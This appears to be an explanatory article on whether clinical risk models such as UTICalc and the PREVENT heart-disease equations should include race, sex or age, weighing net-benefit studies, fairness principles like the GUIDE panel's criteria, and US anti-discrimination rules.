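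| | Cardiovascular disease | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Statin | Preventive drug | CT scan |
| Threshold | 7.5% over ten years | 1.67% over five years | 2% over five years |
| Same decision with and without race | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Net benefit without race, per 10,000 people | 388 | 11 | 158 |
| Gain from using race, per 10,000 people | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |
| Group that gains most | Black | Asian | Hispanic |

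Using race increased net benefit by about 0.5% for cardiovascular disease, 4% for breast cancer and 1% for lung cancer. No group gained more than 17 units per 10,000 people for any disease.

The gains are small because most people's risks are too far from the threshold for race to change their treatment, and those whose treatment does change are mostly close to the threshold, where treating and not treating have almost the same value. For cardiovascular disease, about 200 in 10,000 people received a different decision, and together they gained 2.0 units, or roughly 0.01 each. Their risks were therefore about one percentage point from the threshold on average.

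### When treatment is scarce

The second reason no longer applies when a treatment is too scarce for everyone who would benefit to get it. Suppose a shortage restricts statins to people with a predicted risk above 12%, although the drug is worth taking at any risk above 7.5%. A model without race predicts a risk of 11% for a Black woman whose true risk is 15%. She goes untreated and loses 0.15 − 0.075 = 0.075 units. Without the shortage, she would have received the drug whether or not the model included race.

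Coots and colleagues estimated the effect of such a limit, which would restrict statins to about the riskiest quarter of people. Using race would raise Black patients' net benefit by about 80 units per 10,000, or 15%, from about 533. Some white, Asian and Hispanic patients who would have received the drug under the model without race would no longer qualify. For example, a white man with a true risk of 11.5% and a pooled prediction of 12.5% would lose a drug worth 0.04 units to him. Net benefit is the sum of such gains and losses, so it can't establish whether rationing by race is ethical.

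The example of scarce statins is hypothetical, but donor organs are scarce, and during the COVID-19 pandemic many US states used race-aware rules to allocate scarce treatments. A variable can therefore matter a good deal when a hospital has to choose between patients, even if it hardly matters when doctors advise patients on an affordable drug.

### What the small gains depend on

The most important limitation is that Coots and colleagues assumed the models with race were accurate when they measured how much patients would gain from including race. If the recorded outcomes had label bias, using race could make decisions worse.

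The assumption is clearly false for the cardiovascular model, the pooled cohort equations of 2013. In *Evaluation and Comparison of the PREVENT and Pooled Cohort Equations*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues followed 559,241 members of Kaiser Permanente in Southern California for up to ten years. The pooled cohort equations predicted 1.8 to 2.2 times as many heart attacks and strokes as occurred, depending on the patients' sex and race. If a patient's predicted risk is 9% but his true risk is half that, treating him at a cost of 0.075 loses 0.03 units, though under the framework it would count as a gain of 0.015. For patients like him, the overestimate matters more than whether the model includes race.

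The cardiovascular analysis also could not show any benefit from giving Asian or Hispanic patients their own risk estimates. The pooled cohort equations have versions only for Black and white people, and guidelines allow doctors to use the white version for everyone else. For breast cancer, NHANES had no information on relatives with the disease, so the researchers assigned family histories at random, using the rates for each racial group.

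Other simplifications affect the size of the gains in different directions. A newly fitted model without race could use other predictors that capture some of the same information, making race less valuable. Under guidelines with several thresholds, race could change more decisions, making it more valuable. Small gains per person also add up. Among 50 million people, a gain of 2.0 per 10,000 is equivalent to 10,000 people receiving a treatment they need at no cost.

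The benefit of treatment may also differ between groups. Black women in the United States are less likely than white women to develop breast cancer, but their death rate from it is 40% higher. If preventing a case is worth 1.4 units in one group and 1 in another, and the intervention's burden is 0.02 units in both, it is best to intervene above a risk of about 1.4% in the first group and 2% in the second. The right decision could then differ for two women with the same risk but from different groups. Coots and colleagues acknowledge that including race in a model could be more valuable in such cases. They also considered age, since treating a younger person may save more years of life. The models with and without race correctly selected people of almost the same ages, so counting years of life would have changed little.

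### Catheters for feverish children

In a study of a calculator for urinary tract infections, many decisions changed but the average benefit hardly did. The calculator, UTICalc, estimates the probability of an infection in feverish children aged 2 to 23 months. About 7% of feverish children under two who come to emergency departments have one. To test for it without delay, doctors need to insert a catheter, which is uncomfortable. UTICalc recommends the test when the probability is 2% or more. A second model then adds the urine test results and recommends antibiotics when the probability is 5% or more.

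The original 2018 version used race as an input, with two categories, Black and nonblack. When its developers re-examined it in 2020, they found that removing race would narrow the gap in sensitivity between the groups but would hardly change the number of infections diagnosed. They kept race but added an alert for cases where it had changed the result. In 2022 they replaced race with two other inputs, the duration of the fever and any previous urinary infection.

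*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compared the sensitivity and expected utility of the 2018 and 2022 versions. Expected utility is the average score of a decision's possible results, with each result scored from 0 to 1 and weighted by its probability.

| | 2018 version, with race | 2022 version, without race |
|---|---|---|
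| Gap in sensitivity between Black and nonblack children | 44 points | 14 points |
| Children recommended a catheter | 58.6% | 56.2% |
| Expected utility | 0.9504 | 0.9499 |

The newer version was much fairer by the standard of equal opportunity, which requires equal sensitivity across groups, but its expected utility was almost the same. Overall catheter rates were similar, even though there were many changes for individual children.

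| | Black children | Nonblack children |
|---|---|---|
| Newly recommended a catheter | 27 | 8 |
| No longer recommended a catheter | 7 | 35 |
| Same recommendation | 78 | 137 |

The recommendation changed for 77 of 292 children, or 26%, compared with 5% or fewer of the people in each of the three disease examples. One likely reason is that every input to UTICalc's first model has only two values. Many children therefore have the same predicted risk, and a change to the model can move all of them across the threshold at once. The developers also changed more than race, so it is not possible to tell from the study how many of the 77 recommendations changed because of the change to race.

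The sample is too small to measure sensitivity well. Sensitivity is calculated only from infected children, and if 7% of the 112 Black children were infected, there would be about eight of them. The significance tests are also hard to reconcile with the reported standard deviations. The gap in sensitivity fell by 30 points, twice the standard deviation of that change, and the paper reports a p-value below 0.0001. The difference in expected utility between the two groups fell by 0.0083, three times the standard deviation of that change, but the reported p-value is 0.44. The study therefore only weakly supports its conclusion that removing race improved fairness in predictions but not in outcomes.

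A more basic problem is that Anderson and colleagues based their utility scores on what a patient or insurer would pay, which leaves out the child's pain and any lasting damage from an untreated infection. An emergency visit costs $900 without a catheter and $1,300 with one, plus about $24 for the procedure and $4 for antibiotics. A missed infection means a second visit and antibiotics. The researchers then transformed these costs with a squared formula, adjusted so that the decision would be evenly balanced at a risk of 2%.

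With the published figures, that formula gives a healthy child a score of 0.996 without a catheter and 1.000 with one, so recommending more unnecessary catheters cannot lower the average. A missed infection scores about 0.64, but the calculation takes the probability of one from each version's own predictions. If a child has a true risk of 4% and the model estimates 1%, the model recommends no catheter and the calculation counts only a 1% chance of a missed infection. Adjusting the predictions to match observed infections left the two versions about equal, but that solves the problem only if the adjusted risks are accurate within each racial group.

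A small change in average utility is still plausible, because children close to a 2% threshold have little to gain or lose on average. But an average can hide who is worse off. Under the newer version, more Black children would be catheterized, and some of them would have an infection that the older version would have missed. Fewer nonblack children would be catheterized, and some infections that the older version would have found would be missed.

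### PREVENT and race

The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia*, published in March, replaced the 2018 US cholesterol guideline and adopted PREVENT in place of the pooled cohort equations. The old equations had separate versions by race and sex, whereas PREVENT has separate versions only by sex and adds kidney function.

In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments*, the physician LaShyra Nolen writes that the science seems to have become more accurate once race was removed. PREVENT is more accurate, but its developers changed much else at the same time. The studies behind the old equations enrolled patients between 1968 and 1990. PREVENT uses much more recent data, from more than 6.5 million adults according to the American Heart Association's *PREVENT FAQs*. In the Kaiser study by Zhou and colleagues, PREVENT's predictions were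 between 0.85 and 1.36 times the observed rates across groups, much closer than those of the old equations. Yet both ranked patients equally well, with a 74% chance of giving the higher risk to whichever of two patients had an event sooner. To find out what removing race contributed, researchers would have to fit PREVENT with and without race to the same data.

Calibration within groups shows where a race term might still change predictions. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, tested PREVENT on 361,778 patients in a Northern California health system. They divided patients into ten bands of predicted risk and measured how steeply the observed rate rose with the predicted rate. In their analysis, a slope above 1 means PREVENT underestimates risk, and one below 1 means it overestimates risk.

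| | Heart attack and stroke | Heart failure | All cardiovascular disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.21 | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| White | 1.08 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| Hispanic | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Asian | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

Statin recommendations depend on the risk of heart attack and stroke, which PREVENT underestimates most for Black patients. For cardiovascular disease as a whole, it underestimates risk about equally for Black and white patients. In *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups*, Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that in Southern California, PREVENT predicted a rate of all cardiovascular disease 16% below the observed rate among white adults and 18% above it among Asian adults.

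Net benefit gives a rough measure of how much these errors harm patients. Suppose that Black patients' true risk is 1.21 times the prediction, and that the harms and benefits of treatment balance at the guideline's threshold of 5%. A Black patient with a predicted risk of 4.5% then has a true risk of 5.4%, and loses 0.004 units of net benefit if she goes untreated. Even a Black patient just below the threshold has a true risk of only about 6%, so no one loses more than about 0.01. An Asian patient with a predicted risk of 5.5% and a true risk of 4.7% loses 0.003 from unnecessary treatment.

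A single race term for all Asian patients would make predictions more accurate for some groups and less accurate for others. Yan and colleagues found a slope of 0.77 for heart attack and stroke among Chinese patients and 0.71 among Filipino patients, but 1.01 among Asian Indian patients. Multiplying every Asian patient's risk by 0.86 would make the predictions for Asian Indian patients about 15% too low. Rates of cardiovascular disease also differ between the groups. After adjusting for age and sex, Au and colleagues found 4.1 cases a year per 1,000 Filipino adults and 2.6 per 1,000 Chinese adults.

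Both studies used records from California health systems, so their results may not apply to people elsewhere or without regular care. Yan and colleagues excluded 339,715 patients whose records lacked at least one of PREVENT's inputs. The slope for Black patients was estimated from 631 heart attacks and strokes, and its true value could plausibly be between 1.10 and 1.33.

Dropping age would matter far more than dropping race. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are 40 years old with a risk of 1%, and half are 70 with a risk of 12%. A model without age predicts 6.5% for everyone. At a treatment threshold of 5%, the clinic would treat all the younger patients at a loss of 0.04 units each, or 200 units per 10,000 patients overall. That is a hundred times the gain that Coots and colleagues found from using race for cardiovascular disease. A real model without age would do better than this one,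 because blood pressure and kidney function capture part of the difference. Sex falls between the two in such calculations. If half of the patients are men with a risk of 7% and half are women with a risk of 4%, a model without sex predicts 5.5% for everyone. Treating all the women would then lose 50 units per 10,000 patients.

### New equations and new thresholds

The 2026 guideline changed both the equations and the decision thresholds, so a simple before-and-after comparison combines their effects. Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*. They used NHANES data on 24,199 adults aged 30 to 79 and counted everyone who was already taking a statin or would qualify for one.

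With the old threshold of 7.5%, switching to PREVENT would remove 10.4 million adults from this count. Lowering the threshold to 5% would bring back 7.4 million, for a net reduction of 3.0 million. Much of the drop in the threshold is only apparent, because the old equations overestimated risk. If they overstated it by 40% to 80%, as estimates cited earlier suggest, a score of 7.5% meant a true risk of about 4% to 5%.

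The fall of 10.4 million therefore reflects newer data, new inputs and generally lower estimates, as well as the removal of race. At Vanderbilt's primary care clinics, the average predicted risk was 7.5% under the old equations and 3.6% under PREVENT, according to *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility*.

Under the guideline, a statin is considered reasonable for people with a ten-year risk of 3% to 5%, and also for adults aged 30 to 59 whose 30-year risk is at least 10%. The table shows the percentage-point change from the 2018 guideline in the share of adults who take or qualify for a statin. The first column counts only firm recommendations, and the second adds people for whom a statin is considered reasonable.

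| | Firm recommendations | With "reasonable" added |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | −1.6 | +11.6 |
| Black | −4.3 | +6.2 |
| White | −1.5 | +12.5 |
| Hispanic | −1.1 | +12.1 |
| Asian | −0.9 | +11.0 |
| Women | +0.6 | +11.4 |
| Men | −4.0 | +11.7 |

Black adults lose firm recommendations most often and gain additional ones least often. Diao and colleagues think this is probably because PREVENT no longer assigns Black people a higher starting risk. Some of the lost recommendations were based on estimates that were much too high. But the calibration results suggest that others had gone to patients whose risk PREVENT now understates, most of whom should be close to the threshold. Many of these patients still qualify for a discussion about statins because their predicted risk is 3% or more.

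Among people aged 76 to 79, age limits had a larger effect than race. The share taking or qualifying for a statin rises by 34.6 points, because the 2018 guideline made no risk-based recommendations after 75 and the new one continues to 79. These 2.1 million additional people are most of the reason the net reduction is 3.0 million, when the reduction among people aged 40 to 75 is 5.3 million. Their benefit is less certain, since trials have found weaker effects of statins after 75.

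The rule on 30-year risk makes the largest change and is the main reason the total rises by 20.8 million once "reasonable" recommendations count. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* summarises a study of adults without arterial disease and not on cholesterol-lowering drugs. The study puts the increase at nearly 25 million. It found 16 million people aged 30 to 59 who had a 30-year risk of at least 10% but a ten-year risk below 3%. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* gives a smaller figure, 11.2 million, but its sample represents only 77.8 million adults. In that sample, 16.5% became eligible and 2.1% lost eligibility.

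Doctors can also correct an estimate near a threshold without using race. Khan and Eaton explain that when the decision is uncertain, the guideline suggests a scan to measure calcium in the heart's arteries, especially at predicted risks between 3% and 10%. The scan, if her doctor orders one, may reveal that a Black patient's risk is higher than PREVENT predicts.

A recommendation also has no effect unless the patient gets the drug. Diao and colleagues cite studies showing that, at every level of predicted risk, Black and Hispanic adults without heart disease are less likely than white adults to receive statins that guidelines already recommend. That gap would remain whether or not PREVENT included race.

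## Criteria for using race, sex or age in clinical models

PREVENT gives two patients with the same age, sex and test results the same predicted risk whatever their race, although it underestimates Black patients' risk of heart attack and stroke. People who agree on this can still disagree about whether the equations should include race, because some object to any medical decision that depends on a patient's race, while others object more to giving a disadvantaged group worse predictions.

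### Anticlassification and antisubordination

Anticlassification is the principle that decisions should not use protected characteristics at all. Antisubordination is the principle that decisions should not keep disadvantaged groups worse off, even if avoiding this requires using group membership. Anticlassification concerns a model's inputs, while antisubordination concerns the outcomes for different groups.

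The two principles often lead to the same conclusion. For example, both count against the race adjustment in a score for the risk of dying in hospital from heart failure, which Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) describe in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. The score added three points for any patient who was not Black, so Black patients appeared to be at lower risk and could receive less care.

Anticlassification and antisubordination give opposite answers in an example from GUIDE, the expert guidance on race in clinical models by Ladin and colleagues. Among more than a million US patients with prediabetes (raised blood sugar below the level of diabetes), Black patients were about 35% more likely than white patients to develop diabetes. A model without race underestimated their risk. Suppose a health system offers a lifestyle programme to the quarter of patients with the highest predicted risks. GUIDE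 reports that Black patients would make up 31% of this group under the model without race and 51% under the model with it. Anticlassification rules out the model with race, because two patients whose records differ only in race could get different offers. Antisubordination favours it, because under the model without race, some white patients would get offers ahead of Black patients at higher risk.

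The exact percentages are doubtful. For Black patients to fill 51% of the places in the top quarter, they would have to make up at least 13% of all patients. That is about their share of the US population, and at that share nearly every Black patient would have to qualify. The figures may instead be the share of Black patients who qualify. Either way, the model that includes race selects more Black patients.

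Strict anticlassification would also prohibit using age and sex, which few people want to remove from medicine, and it is unclear how the principle applies to inputs that merely correlate with race. Antisubordination does not specify how much other patients should give up. If the programme has a fixed number of places, each extra place for a Black patient leaves one fewer for other patients.

### The GUIDE panel's test

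The 14 members of the GUIDE panel came from fields including medicine, statistics, computer science, ethics and law. They used a modified Delphi process, in which experts vote anonymously, see the results, discuss them and vote again. Over five two-hour video meetings between November 2020 and November 2021, they expanded an initial list of seven items to 31. Each item needed at least 75% of those voting to agree. Two patient focus groups also gave their views. The final items reflect what a varied group of US experts could accept, and Ladin and colleagues say another group might weigh the same harms differently.

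GUIDE defines algorithmic bias as a difference in a model's accuracy between racial groups, and assesses it mainly by calibration. Its definition of algorithmic fairness requires that decisions do not systematically favour one protected group over another. A hospital can therefore use a model that is unbiased in this sense to distribute care unfairly.

For decisions that doctors and patients make together, the panel agreed that a model may include race only if its effect on predictions meets all of these conditions:

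- It is statistically robust.
- It is clinically meaningful, so that it can change the decision for some patients.
- It is independent of other attributes that clinicians can find out.

The last condition would rule out using race in the earlier example, where the patient's district fully explained the difference in risk, if the clinic could record the district. The condition on clinical meaning is easier to meet. In Coots and colleagues' study of three diseases, race changed enough decisions to meet it, although the average gain was tiny. Ladin and colleagues acknowledge that even when the test permits race, a model without it may often be preferable if the benefit is modest, and they leave the weighing to judgement.

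The panel also wanted developers to explain why they included race, and clinicians to tell patients when a model uses it. Developers should check for label bias too, but they do not always need to know why a group's risk is higher. For example, if doctors miss more diabetes in Black patients, the records understate their risk, so missed diagnoses cannot explain why their recorded risk is higher than that of white patients.

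### Shared decisions and rationing

A man deciding whether to have a prostate biopsy wants to know his true risk of cancer. If the estimate is too high, he may have an unnecessary biopsy, and if it is too low, he may leave a cancer untreated. By contrast, a patient hoping for a scarce drug benefits from a higher predicted risk, whether or not it is accurate, because it moves her up the queue. GUIDE's terms for the two situations, "non-polar" for the biopsy and "polar" for the drug, come from *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020).

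For shared decisions, GUIDE prioritizes accuracy. Ladin and colleagues warn that more care is not always good for a group, since overtreatment also does harm. For rationing, the panel agreed that the decision to include race should depend mainly on whether doing so reduces disparities.

In an invented example, a hospital has 100 courses of a drug that halves the risk of severe illness. It has 300 patients from an advantaged group and 100 from a disadvantaged group, who differ only in race. A model without race gives every patient the same predicted risk, so the hospital draws lots. If the model includes race, the hospital gives the drug to the group at higher risk.

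| | Disadvantaged group at 12% risk, advantaged group at 6% | Disadvantaged group at 6% risk, advantaged group at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Courses for the disadvantaged group, without race | 25 | 25 |
| Courses for the disadvantaged group, with race | 100 | 0 |
| Severe cases prevented, without race | 3.75 | 5.25 |
| Severe cases prevented, with race | 6 | 6 |

When the disadvantaged group has the higher risk, using race prevents more illness and directs the drug to that group. Some US states made this argument for race-aware rules on COVID-19 treatments. When the disadvantaged group has the lower risk, using race still prevents slightly more illness, but the group gets none of the drug. GUIDE's rule for rationing would then favour leaving race out, although this would result in 0.75 more severe cases.

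A critic could call this inconsistent, because Ladin and colleagues defend race-aware models partly on the principle that patients with equal risk should be treated equally, yet the hospital in the second case would give patients with different risks the same treatment. The panel would have to answer that reducing disparities sometimes matters more than preventing the most illness. That is a moral position, and people who reject it will not accept the rule. When such principles conflict, the panel recommends a fair procedure with public reasons, a say for those affected and a right of appeal.

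A decision can also change from one kind to the other. Advice about statins, for example, would become rationing if the drug ran short. A single estimate can also serve both kinds of decision. Doctors use the same estimate of kidney function to choose a drug dose, where the patient needs accuracy, and to decide when waiting time for a transplant begins, where a lower estimate helps the patient. GUIDE's criteria could therefore permit race in an equation for one purpose and exclude it for the other.

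### Each patient's welfare

*Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions* (Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani, 2022) argues that doctors should use any variable that improves predictions, including race. It assumes that a doctor's only aim is to choose the treatment with the best expected result for the patient. Under that assumption, extra information, such as a patient's race, cannot make the choice worse, because the doctor can always ignore it.

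The net benefit formula from the previous section gives a simple version of the argument. Treatment at cost c is worth r − c to a patient with risk r, so the best decision is worth max(r − c, 0). Suppose a share w of otherwise similar patients have risk r₂ and the rest have risk r₁. Then

w × max(r₂ − c, 0) + (1 − w) × max(r₁ − c, 0) ≥ max(wr₂ + (1 − w)r₁ − c, 0).

The left side is the value of deciding separately for each group, and the right side is the value of making one decision for both groups based on their average risk. Neither group can do worse with separate decisions, because each gets the best decision for its own risk. This result holds regardless of what race is a proxy for or how good a proxy it is.

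Manski and colleagues then add an earlier period in which racism and poverty damage some people's health. They still conclude that a doctor who meets a patient in the second period should give the best available treatment, although society should act on those causes in the first. They put the burden of proof on opponents of using race, who should explain why doctors may use other observable characteristics but not race, and why the benefit of omitting race outweighs the harm to care.

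The mathematics is sound, but it applies only if the doctor knows the true risks. Label bias or a small sample can make a race-aware prediction worse. The argument also does not cover rationing, where one patient's gain is another's loss, or any effects of using race beyond the patient's own treatment. Many opponents worry most about those wider effects. Manski and colleagues accept that people may pursue goals other than patients' health, and ask them to state these goals clearly.

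### Compensation and reward

In *This One Factor Could Make Or Break How Useful AI Will Be*, Basu starts from equality of opportunity instead of total welfare. On this view, it is unjust for people to have worse health because of circumstances they can't control, such as racism or their parents' poverty, and society should compensate them. Differences that result from people's own efforts under the same circumstances are acceptable, and society may reward the effort.

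Basu ran simulations in which race was purely a social category that stood in for circumstances. Whether a model should include race depended on its purpose.

| Purpose of the model | Example | Effect of race |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose a condition the patient already has | Urinary infection | Leaving it out increases inequity |
| Predict an outcome in order to compensate for circumstances | Survival with kidney failure, to find the most vulnerable | Leaving it out increases inequity |
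| Predict an outcome in order to reward those who will do best | Survival after a kidney transplant | Including it can increase disparities |

The last row shows why an accurate prediction can be the wrong basis for rationing. If poverty and racism shorten Black patients' lives after a transplant, a model that uses race to predict who will live longest will penalise them for those disadvantages.

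Basu and the GUIDE panel can disagree about whether the same equation should include race. Estimating present kidney function is diagnosis, so Basu seems to allow race wherever it improves the estimate. The GUIDE panel would leave race out of decisions about scarce kidneys if including it lowered Black patients' priority. Basu's distinction is also hard to apply when circumstances shape effort. Someone who lives far from shops that sell fresh food may eat badly without being responsible for it, and Basu does not count such differences in diet as effort to reward. Basu adds that other theories of fairness might lead to different recommendations.

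### A gain for every group

A variable can improve a model's overall accuracy while making its predictions worse for some of the people who supply it. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, propose a test to prevent this. Developers train the model with and without the group variables, and compare the error rates in every group, including combinations such as women over 60. The model passes if, for each group g,

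error in g without the variables − error in g with them ≥ 0,

and if no group would get better predictions by claiming to belong to another. If a model fails, some patients would do better by lying about their group or refusing to state it.

Age and sex can fail this test. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained a model to detect sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep.

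| Group | People | Error without age and sex | Error with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women aged 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men aged 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

Adding age and sex reduced the overall error but increased it for younger men and older women. The losses in the table are small, about one man and three women, and come from the data used to build the model, but the researchers found the same effects in test data. Such losses can occur when a model has a single term for sex and a separate one for age group, which gives being female the same effect at every age. If the effect actually varies with age, the terms that fit most people best can be wrong for a particular combination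 of age and sex.

Suriyakumar and colleagues found similar problems with the same simple kind of model in other medical data. When judged by error rates, the model broke at least one of the two conditions for some group in four of six datasets. More flexible models fixed some of these failures but caused others, so the researchers recommend checking each model instead of relying on one method.

They also studied 2,066 critically ill patients with kidney injury, about half of whom died in intensive care. Adding race and sex together reduced the overall error in predicting death by 1.4 percentage points, but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men. The comparison does not isolate the effect of race, and the test sample had only about 400 patients across six groups. The error fell by 3.5 points for Black women, but the model was still wrong about 55.5% of them, so a model can satisfy the test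 for a group and still be useless to it.

The result can also depend on the measure of performance. In the colorectal cancer study by Khor and colleagues, adding race improved calibration for Black patients but slightly lowered their net benefit at the 5% threshold. The test assumes that people want accurate predictions, so it does not apply to rationing.

When a group gets worse predictions with the variable, developers can give its members predictions from a model without it. In the kidney example, this would still require knowing which patients are Black men. *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (2023) proposes letting each patient decide whether to state their group, after seeing how much accuracy they can expect to gain. Patients who decline should get predictions from a model built without that information. If the system guesses their group instead, their predictions may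 be worse than if it had ignored groups.

### The case for removing race

Vyas and colleagues list 13 clinical tools that adjusted for race. They argue that developers too often included race because it correlated with an outcome, without knowing what it represented. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons included race in its heart surgery calculator while acknowledging that it did not know why the correlation existed. Changing a low-risk bypass patient's recorded race from white to Black raised the predicted risk of death from 0.492% to 0.586%. A score for kidney stones gave three extra points, out of a possible 13, to patients who were not Black. A later study found that race did not predict stones.

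Vyas and colleagues want doctors to ask whether robust evidence supports an adjustment, whether a plausible causal mechanism justifies it, and whether it would relieve or worsen health inequities. Many institutions have gone further and removed race from their algorithms. Obstetrics and nephrology did so quickly, by 2021, according to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*. Nine major hospitals in New York City removed race-based algorithms in a campaign that began that year, according to the Digital Medicine Society's *Removing harmful race-based clinical algorithms*. The hospital group Mass General Brigham set out to eliminate race from its medical calculators because it considered race a social construct and a poor proxy for genetic difference, according to *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism*.

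The main disagreement with GUIDE is over whether a demographic variable needs a causal mechanism to justify its use. Ladin and colleagues reply that prediction needs only a stable correlation. Each side is right about some tools. When researchers can later check whether a patient had a heart attack, they can test a race term without knowing why it works. Lung equations define what counts as healthy, so researchers also need to know why race predicts lung function.

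**Coarse categories.** A calculator that estimated the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean subtracted points for being Black and for being Hispanic. Vyas and colleagues ask whether a Black Hispanic woman from the Dominican Republic should receive both deductions, and whether a kidney equation should adjust for race if a patient has a white mother and a Black father. Guidelines did not cover either case, and a small difference in how a clerk fills in a form could change such a patient's care.

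The usual reply is that a crude category can still improve predictions, since a model without race puts everyone into a single, even cruder category. This is a good argument for patients who resemble others in their recorded group, but not for the woman from the Dominican Republic. Developers could test predictions separately for people of mixed ancestry, though these groups are often too small for reliable results.

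**Racialised medicine.** Differences between racial groups often reflect racism, but a race term in a model can make them look biological. Doctors may then adjust for a disparity instead of trying to end it. The American Medical Association's *Call race-based algorithms what they are* presents the argument that these tools reinforce racial essentialism, the belief that races differ by nature. David Jones, who co-wrote *Hidden in Plain Sight*, told The EDU Ledger that doctors' use of race gives people a precedent for thinking "that race is real" and encourages its use elsewhere in society.

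Ladin and colleagues accept much of this. Their panel agreed that using race in clinical models implicitly encourages racialised medicine, so they wanted to limit it to cases where omitting race would harm people of colour. Defenders can add that a weight for race in a prediction model does not imply a biological difference, and that ignoring a higher risk does not remove its cause. Doctors may still misread the weight. Nobody has measured this harm on the same scale as net benefit, so comparing the two requires judgement. Where race adds as little net benefit as it did for the three diseases Coots and colleagues studied, even a modest social harm could outweigh the gain.

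**Stigma and trust.** Patients may feel that a doctor who enters their race is treating them as a type. LaShyra Nolen writes in Undark that using the old heart calculator "often left a pit in my stomach", and that appointments are often too short to explain why it requires race. Black Americans already report more distrust of doctors than white Americans do. Ladin and colleagues list loss of trust as a potential harm, but know of no direct evidence that including race in a model causes it. They recommend telling patients when a model uses race. Disclosure respects patients, though it could increase the discomfort that Nolen describes. Patients might also lose trust if they later learn that their doctor knowingly used a less accurate model.

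Once a race term makes a model fit, developers have less reason to find out what race was standing in for and measure it directly. The study behind the birth calculator found that marital status and type of insurance also predicted success, but the developers left both out and kept race. Developers therefore already leave out some predictive variables, which weakens Manski's challenge to explain why race should be treated differently from other predictors. For kidney donors, some researchers have proposed replacing race with a test for variants of the APOL1 gene, which are associated with ancestry and with the risk of transplant failure.

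Manski and Mullahy agree that better measurements should replace race, and they describe the need for race as temporary. They disagree with Jones about what to do in the meantime. Removing race does not by itself produce a better test. UTICalc's developers had substitutes ready when they dropped race, and laboratories could already measure cystatin C. Zink and colleagues warn that without a substitute, a model may give the same weight for every patient to information that is less accurate for Black patients, such as family history.

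Deleting race may also fail to achieve what critics of race correction want. Abdalla and colleagues, who include Jones, oppose race correction but argue that removing it is not enough. They examine models that take race as an input, use measurements already corrected for race, infer race from other data, or have separate versions for each race. In each case, they find that the intuitive fix leaves bias behind, often because past corrections have shaped the data. They call for models whose reasoning people can inspect and audit. Vyas and colleagues still support using race to study disparities.

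### Why age and sex are rarely contested

The 1999 kidney equation adjusted for sex as well as race, lowering estimates for women by about 26%. Critics campaigned only against the race adjustment, and the 2021 replacement still uses sex. Of 68 studies of machine learning for kidney disease, 43 included gender in the model and 12 included race or ethnicity, according to *Predict, diagnose, and treat chronic kidney disease with machine learning*. *A translational perspective towards clinical AI fairness* argues that some sensitive variables are so relevant to diagnosis and treatment that doctors cannot ignore them. It considers race particularly difficult because a racial difference may reflect biased care or a real difference between populations.

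One reason to treat race differently from age and sex is that hospitals often record it wrongly. They can record age accurately from a date of birth. Sex is usually easier to record than race, but two categories do not describe everyone. For example, a patient who has taken hormones for years may have a muscle mass unlike the average for either recorded sex. The three variables therefore differ in reliability by degree, and developers can measure how much.

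Age and sex also have better understood effects on the body. For example, kidney function declines with age, and men have more muscle on average. But some differences between women and men in medical records come from how doctors respond to their symptoms, so a sex term can copy errors in the records, just as a race term can. Understanding how sex causes one effect therefore doesn't justify every use of sex in a model.

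The historical argument is that scientists used supposed biological differences between races to defend slavery and segregation, so a race term can lend support to a false and dangerous idea. Medicine has also treated women unjustly, but female and male bodies do differ in some ways. Age is different because everyone who lives long enough passes through each age group. A rule that favours the young can therefore treat people equally over their whole lives, while a rule that disadvantages a race affects the same people throughout their lives. This defence of using age is weaker for patients who could not have had the treatment when they were young.

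These reasons justify more caution about race, especially where it adds little, but age and sex still need testing, as the sleep apnoea model shows. The strongest reason for keeping age is that it affected decisions far more than race did in the earlier examples. The case for including sex depends more on the disease.

### Legal limits

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rule (Federal Register, 2024) applies this to "patient care decision support tools", including both simple calculators and AI. Providers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The rule does not ban such inputs or prescribe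 a fairness metric. Tools that use age or sex but not race are not exempt.

LeadingAge, an association of care providers, reports that a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the rule in October 2025, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*. The decision concerned gender identity. HHS (2026) told providers on 1 June that the rule's core protections were still in effect. The Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which include sections on sex discrimination and insurance coverage but not the section on decision tools.

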